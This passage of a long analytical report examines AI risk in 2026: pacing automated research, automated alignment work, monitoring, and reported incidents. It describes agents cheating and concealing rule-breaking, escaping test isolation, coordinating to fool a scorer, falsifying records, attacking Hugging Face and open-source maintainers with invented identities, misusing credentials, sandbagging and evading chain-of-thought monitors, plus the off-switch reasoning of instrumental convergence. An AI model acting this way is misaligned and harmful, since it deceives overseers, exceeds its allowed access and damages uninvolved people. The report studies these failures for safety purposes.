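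Amodei prefers a waiting period. Under the legislation he proposed in November, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The group stresses that these figures are medians of wide distributions. The rule works better than delaying a single training run because it slows the feedback from each model to the next.

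### What automated safety researchers have done

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether AI could speed up alignment research as it was already speeding up capability research. In an experiment described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In a larger test that August, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten faults to fix, including deception, flattery of users, invented facts and "reward hacking", which means exploiting a flaw in the measure of success.

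For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. A monitor then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents then shared what they had learned.

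The score measured how much of the distance to perfection a method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a training method raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70%, it would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers used a geometric mean to combine several benchmarks for each fault, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall.

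The agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the lowest result for flattery and the highest for reward hacking. These methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed an average of 20%.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents typically tried between 150 and 220 methods for each fault. But trying many methods cheaply is a large part of what AI would contribute to this work. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150.

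Anthropic also tested a situation closer to the one developers will face, in which a weaker model has to help align a stronger one. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the test covered only the same ten faults, so methods aimed at those faults could score nearly as well as full alignment training without improving the model as broadly. Chen and colleagues warn that their finding does not directly apply to overall alignment.

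They chose these faults partly because public benchmarks already measured them. Many remaining problems have no such benchmark, including how to find out what a model knows but does not reveal and how to supervise work that people cannot check. Anthropic also notes that some faults may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, and that it did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

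These results make a large speed-up plausible for part of control research. But once AI does that part almost instantly, the total time depends on the rest. If AI could not speed up five of the ten years of work in the example, the research would miss a four-year deadline however fast AI did the other five. Human researchers may therefore be most useful turning vague safety problems into ones that a program can score, which would move work from the slow part to the fast one.

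### Relying on helpers of unproven alignment

About 2.4% of the agents' runs contained attempts to cheat. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others concealed a step that broke the rules. The researchers had Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, read the transcripts to find these runs, which they then excluded. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warned that future models might not.

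A flawed AI does limited damage in alignment research when researchers can test its method against a benchmark. Without a benchmark, a person has to judge the method and may approve a subtle mistake or a deliberate one. Amodei accepts this point in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, where he calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but says that people may not be able to trust its work.

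Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes how such errors could build up. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that a misaligned agent inside an AI company could influence the training of the next model and sabotage the tests meant to reveal the problem. The next model would then be misaligned too, and more capable. They call this a "misalignment cycle". It requires only that a company delegate important work to systems whose aims it cannot verify, so it could happen without an intelligence explosion.

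People at these companies already read very little of what the agents do. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, people read at most about one in a million. This is less alarming if the monitors pick out the worst cases, but that also needs checking.

Competition makes the problem worse. Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person, according to Pistillo and colleagues, so removing people entirely could make those sessions up to five times faster. Human review is slow, but some of it should not be hurried, and a company could appear to meet its deadline by skipping that review. For now, people set the overall direction and make the major decisions about training and release.

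### Whether developers would use the time

Developers slowed down several times in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It spent the time strengthening and attacking its research environments and extending its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

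Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called these changes a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed a predictable pace that outsiders could verify, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and used some of them to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

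In an external pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

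The September pause is good evidence that a short delay can improve security, since OpenAI found real faults in 11 days. It is much weaker evidence that a delay can improve alignment. Better security makes it harder for a model to escape, but it does not change what the model tends to do when it finds a way out. Both of OpenAI's pauses also came after something had gone wrong, and waiting for that is a poor policy for faults that people might be unable to reverse.

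### Why one company cannot gain much time alone

The time to learn control runs out when any developer builds advanced AI that it cannot control. If the leading company is six months ahead and pauses for a year, it postpones that date by at most six months and loses its lead. So each company could refuse to slow down first even if it would prefer that everyone slow down.

Anthropic had once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is sound for one company, but it means the commitment lapses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good safety practices to attract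 staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that this works best for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

In July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter about the same problem. According to The AI Daily Brief, they wrote that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and IFP, a think tank, counted more than 1,300 signatories in all. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI research. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

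Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is more sceptical about the danger, finding it unclear how far automated research would accelerate AI or create severe risks. It still supports setting thresholds now for when a slowdown should begin. That seems sensible even to someone who doubts premise 3, because there may not be enough time to negotiate the rules later.

OpenAI complained in November that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". Evaluators with access to each company could check what standards it follows. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The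 accord includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Audits do not themselves slow development, but they could make a later agreement to slow down easier to trust.

In November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before each new threshold. The proposal would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, or how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the company did not say who would verify the limits or what would happen to a developer that broke them. Amodei wants a law that lets the government block dangerous training and releases,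 which would solve the enforcement problem for American companies.

An American slowdown would not bind China. Amodei opposes any slowdown that lets authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and Lifland thinks the American lead is far shorter than the many years he considers necessary. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China.

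According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The United States and China did agree later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but that agreement does not limit how fast they develop AI.

By December 2026, the firmest commitments were short ones made by individual companies. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research during the model's first 14 days. Lifland estimates that keeping to this rule throughout the automation of AI research would delay the main milestones by about two to four weeks. The postponed training run adds two or three days, bringing the total delay to about a month at best, while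 Amodei himself had asked for a year or two.

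## Whether more capable models are harder to control

How much time people need to learn to control advanced AI depends partly on whether each new model is harder to control than the last. If it is, the remaining work grows as the deadline approaches. People often confuse the claim that more capable models do more harm when they fail with the claim that they fail more often.

There is little doubt about the harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If Astra ignores its instructions, it can therefore reach systems that Sol could not. People also tend to give better models more work and wider access. The overall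 effect is roughly:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose a new model fails half as often per task as the old one, but people give it three times as many tasks and each failure does twice the damage. Expected harm then triples. A lower failure rate reduces expected harm only if it outweighs the combined increase in tasks and damage per failure.

Whether the failure rate itself goes up with capability is much less clear.

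### Why a better model might fail more often

The main theoretical argument is instrumental convergence, the idea behind Hinton's warning that AI systems would seek more control whatever their task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose a system would finish its task 90% of the time if people left it alone, but there is a 20% chance that they will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 72%, but would be 90% if it could disable the off switch without anyone noticing. Disabling the switch would improve its chances by the same amount whether the task was to cure a disease or to fill a warehouse, even if the system had no wish to survive.

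Capability matters because a clumsy attempt to tamper with the switch can backfire. If people notice half of all attempts and shut the system down each time, its chance of finishing the task falls to 45%, so a system that aims only to finish the task should leave the switch alone. If they notice one attempt in ten, the chance rises to 81%, and tampering becomes the better choice. Because the goal is the same in both cases, a system could behave well while it was weak, and people could learn little from its good record about what it would do later.

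This reasoning assumes the system pursues a fixed outcome and gives no weight to people's wish to stay in charge. A system that mainly aims to follow its users' current instructions would have a reason to leave the switch alone even if it could safely disable it.

One argument that more capable models are harder to control is based on how they are trained. Developers can reward only what their graders can detect. If a grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, a model that tampers with the tests gets the same reward as one that fixes the program. Weak models rarely find a way to tamper, but stronger models find one more often, and reinforcement learning then makes the tampering more frequent.

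### Whether the failures are purposeful

Sceptics reply that language models have no fixed goals of their own. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (*The Hot Mess of AI*, 2026) point out that developers must train a language model before it will steer towards a particular outcome, and that this is hard to do reliably. They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

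To test this, they typically gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of 0, because all its error is bias. If it picks a different answer each time, most of its error is variance and its incoherence is close to 1. If a model consistently pursued a wrong goal, its error would be mostly bias.

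The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, software bugs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time, which is hard to reconcile with a settled aim of staying switched on.

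Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more coherent and sometimes less, though that trend was noisy. The researchers separately trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so larger models improved more at finding the right target than at moving towards it steadily.

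However, incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, with 6 from bias and 4 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 4, with 1 from bias and 3 from variance. Incoherence is 40% for the small model and 75% for the larger one. The ratio does not measure how much systematic error remains or how much damage that error could do.

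The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives suited those tasks well. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would account for most of the error as models improve, because other kinds of error would shrink. This is the same concern as in the argument about graders. The results therefore count against the idea of a model with a stable secret goal, but do little to address the worry that training could reward the wrong thing.

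Another reply is that more capable models are also better at following instructions, so they are less likely to misread a request or delete the wrong file. But a model can have the capability to understand an instruction without the propensity to obey it, as a large number of agents showed in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that month that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account.

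On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments in which tens of thousands of agents took ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires each agent to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

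Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any string obtained improperly, so most of their later effort went into fooling this check. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. On 11 July about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

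As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check. The agents could simply have submitted the strings and passed.

Hundreds of agents kept up a joint project for days and divided the work among themselves, which is too coherent to call a hot mess. But the project's aim was a passing score, so it fits the argument about graders much better than the idea that models have long-term plans of their own. It also gives some support to instrumental convergence, because the agents sought allies, information and access to outside systems, and tried to falsify the record of what they had done, even though their goal was only a test result. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

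METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls when drafting.

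### Breaches in other tests

Anthropic's incidents were smaller, but the company learned more about why they happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained access to real systems four times during exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. They also ran without the cyber safeguards used in released versions. No model coordinated with another, hid its actions or pursued anything beyond the exercise.

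In the worst case, Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to approved organisations, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers replayed the run from several points and added stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

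Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After the replays, it also blamed the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. An unreleased research model with about the same capability as Mythos 5 did somewhat better. It spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, reached the wrong answer, and stopped attacking as soon as it realised its mistake. This may have been luck, because it continued in most replays.

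In July, AISI had an incident while testing several models on a cyber challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, of which AISI attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes one in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

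AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the classifiers that normally block attacks. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" in these circumstances.

Missing safeguards explain how the models could reach real targets, but they do not excuse a model that continues after learning that its target is a real person with no part in the test. The missing safeguards matter more for judging how likely such failures are in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. It also found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

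Some failures happened outside deliberate cyber tests, and others were found before they could do harm. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. That month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that the model had a fault, but also that its developer found the fault in time and acted on it.

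### One pair of models, two rankings

Separate incidents are hard to compare because the models faced different tasks under different rules. Two sets of tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra allow a closer comparison.

AISI tested Astra and Sol in a simulation before Astra's release, with the cyber classifiers off. It counted how often a model, without being asked, completed a *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software that other people build on or install. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

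Part of the rise from zero to 29.2% may reflect the more capable models' greater skill rather than a greater willingness to behave badly, because a supply-chain attack is difficult and only completed attacks were counted. Astra was also more cautious in one respect, as it often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply probably wasn't written by a person.

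OpenAI compared the same two models on ordinary work, using a simulation built from more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 and 73. Astra therefore received one flag in about 1,600 tasks and Sol one in about 740, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Astra's flagged actions included bypassing a safeguard on a live system and using a credential it had found to read staff messages. It also searched for credentials more often than Sol.

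Astra is about twice as safe as Sol by OpenAI's measure and more than four times as dangerous by AISI's. Both results can be right, because training had probably made Astra better behaved in the situations that OpenAI's developers see every day, while its greater skill and persistence showed in a situation where an attack was useful. OpenAI's result is more relevant to an office choosing a model, but AISI's matters more for existential risk, because a disaster would come from rare situations in which a forbidden action helps the model finish its task.

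### Whether people can still detect a failure

Tests of this kind are useful only if models behave the same way outside them. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% over a single training run. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results become less reassuring as this ability grows.

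Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and gave it to two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so those actions don't show that they would do the same in a real one. But Mythos 5 had also said its environment was simulated, when it was on the real internet. AISI also names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results, and nobody yet knows the size or direction of the effect.

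Developers also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to catch bad intentions early. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

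Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so they are much stronger evidence of a growing ability to hide than of any tendency to do so. The trend is still worrying, and it has continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests in November, GPT-6.2 Astra had alignment results similar to its predecessor's but was more aware of being tested and in some cases better at evading monitors.

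A monitor can also fail when a model is not trying to hide anything. Anthropic tested a newer monitor that reads chains of thought on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it missed the incident because it accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation. Other monitors caught the run, which is a good reason to use several kinds.

A better-aligned model can still produce more undetected failures if monitors miss a larger share of them. Suppose an older model fails 100 times and its monitors miss 10% of the failures, while a newer one fails 50 times and its monitors miss 40%. The number of undetected failures doubles from 10 to 20.

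### Whether there is a trend

The following comparisons set an older model against a newer one, which usually means a more capable one.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed attack in AISI's simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% |
| Serious flags on OpenAI's coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 | GPT-6 Astra, 34 |
| Severe harm in Anthropic's recreated incident | Mythos 5, about 80% | Mythos 5.1, about 30% |
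| Cheating in AISI's cyber tests | GPT-5.4, 14.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.6% |

The Decoder describes a study of five models in which every model cheated, but there is no sign that the stronger ones cheated more. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 475 runs and is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the three OpenAI models are hard to tell apart.

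One of the four measures rises, two fall and one hardly moves, so they don't show that failures become more frequent as capability grows. They don't show that failures become less frequent either, because developers had trained the newer models with these faults in mind, and a fault that nobody had looked for might have become more common. The contrast between Mythos 5 and the models that replaced it suggests that the details of training matter more than capability. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to its reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, but it could not find a single root cause of the problem in Mythos 5.

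The number of incidents in 2026 is also weak evidence of a trend. Companies were running far more agents than before, with better tools and longer tasks, and they were searching harder for failures. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Establishing a trend would require running the same tests, with the same safeguards, on successive models from several companies. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the proposed fix addresses that cause.

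Anthropic rates the risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as low, and METR rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low too. Both ratings are consistent with everything in this record, because the agents were pursuing test results and their attacks did limited damage. But a low rating for today's models depends heavily on their limited aims and on people's ability to notice when something goes wrong, and that ability is getting weaker.

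That is the strongest evidence for premise 3 in the record. Developers have been able to reduce faults once they knew about them, as the optimists predicted. However, Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how reckless Mythos 5 was, and the company learned of it from an attack on real systems. If this remains the normal way to find faults, people will need to be able to survive and repair the first serious failure of each new model.

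## Whether a capable, uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe

OpenAI's agents spent several days on the project that led them to attack Hugging Face, and they did limited damage. To threaten humanity as a whole, an uncontrolled system would need a great deal of power over people and the physical world. Premise 4 depends on how easily a system can turn intellectual ability into that kind of power.

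Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that causing a catastrophe would be hard in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI, as they did with electricity and the internet, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant.

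### How AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often conflate. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products. Individuals and firms then decide to use the products. The last stage is *diffusion*, the spread of the technology into actual use, which often requires whole industries to reorganise. Benchmarks measure only progress in methods, while most of the benefit and harm comes from use.

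The later stages can take decades. Electricity made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

A better method does not remove these delays, especially where mistakes do serious damage. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developing them took more than two decades because nobody could safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road to collect data.

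The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the long delay reflects how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, and that can improve. This is only partly convincing, because a teenager also brings sixteen years of experience with moving objects, and a carmaker has to prove that its car is safe however quickly the car learned.

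The two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that such figures combine very different uses. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. They add that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after those models came out.

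The 2026 business figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. On the same Census question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031. Large companies are moving faster. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

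The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. This could happen if writing code is a little over a third of the work behind a release. Doing that part 2.8 times as fast would produce only about 30% more releases, because testing, design and decisions would take as long as before.

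### Whether slow adoption protects anyone

These figures describe ordinary firms, but the AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive users matter more than the average ones. It names AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know the tools best. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about catastrophe.

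Adoption inside AI companies can be very fast. While the share of American firms using AI rose by four percentage points, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose by more than 25, by the company's own count. The two numbers measure different things, but given the gap, it is hard to believe that the speed of adoption in factories and hospitals determines the speed inside an AI laboratory.

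A system that breaks into computers doesn't need anyone to adopt it either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They meant human attackers, but the same would be true of an escaped system.

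Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. Thompson agreed with them that AI's effects on jobs would be slow, but disagreed about safety. His position is consistent, and they had already said that readers could accept their economic argument without accepting the one about safety.

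Slow adoption limits how much people put under AI control, but it offers no protection against a system that can take control without permission. If no power company lets AI run its grid, an uncontrolled system has to break into the grid, which is harder than already being in charge of it.

### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. In their view, people can try to prevent a disaster either by stopping capable systems from acquiring dangerous power or by ensuring that powerful systems use it well. Researchers who worry about superintelligence usually doubt that people can keep capable systems from gaining such power, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into limiting power.

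Intelligence and power are different. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) mocks the confusion between them by pointing out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power depended on the people who obeyed him, and no reasoning test would have measured it. This should reassure anyone who thinks a brilliant system would automatically rule the world, though it is less reassuring about a less brilliant system that many people are used to obeying.

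Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people, because people can use AI too. They think modern humans are powerful mainly because of their tools, and that AI alone should be compared with people working with AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, much of the remaining error in such tasks comes from chance, which greater intelligence cannot remove.

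The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI ability should stop at the human level. It says that in 1980 one might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but researchers later found individuals who did better, and then teams who did better still. It also mocks the claim that superintelligence is incoherent because intelligence has no single scale, pointing out that a jumbo jet is larger than a person even though size has no single scale either.

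Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this missed their point, since they expect human forecasting to keep improving with better tools. But people working with AI can match AI only if they still contribute something and can trust the AI they use, and the comparison assumes both. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. And if people can't trust their AI assistant, it won't help them much against another untrustworthy system.

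### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep capable systems from gaining power mostly through methods that engineers already use. Auditors can test a system before release and regularly afterwards, and monitors can alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a system gets only the access it needs for its task, so an agent that writes invoices cannot change the payroll. Designers can also make important actions reversible and build in automatic shutdowns.

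They don't want a person to approve every action, because reviewers under pressure tend to approve things without checking them, and a company that reviews everything may lose to one that doesn't. They still expect companies to want reliable AI, because unreliable AI is bad for business. They give the example of self-driving cars, where Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and pulled ahead of Cruise, which was more aggressive and lost its licence.

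They think this process would catch a dangerous system early. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that such a system would have failed at something simpler long before anyone gave it that much responsibility. For example, if a robot robbed a shop because its owner wanted paperclips quickly, the owner would stop sending it on errands.

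The AI Futures Project responds with the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an update in 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owner briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. So not every company does the testing that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

The AI Futures Project's deeper objection is that security measures such as good passwords and spam filters work against ordinary criminals but not against a determined intelligence service. Intelligence services themselves don't rely on locks alone, because an employee with the keys might be working for the other side. They also try to ensure that their employees are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is alignment. The group accepts that control is useful while AI is close to human level, mainly because it gives people time to find something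 better.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The incidents of 2026 make that difficult to accept. Some of the failures were simple, such as a test environment that should not have had internet access, and giving systems only the access they needed would have prevented them. That supports their view that ordinary engineering can do a lot. But the companies that failed to apply it were among the best-equipped in the world, and the newest models can defeat defences that stopped earlier ones.

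Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that its true probability is zero. They contrast an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, where better measurements could settle the question, with nuclear war, where more research could not. The AI Futures Project doubts that the two kinds of risk are so different, since unknown facts, such as a leader's secret plans, could also decide whether a nuclear war happens. It compares dismissing speculative risks to refusing, as some people did in early 2020, to plan for a coronavirus pandemic until somebody had proved that one was coming. It adds that a danger 50 years away would still be worth preparing for.

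### Takeover by AI systems

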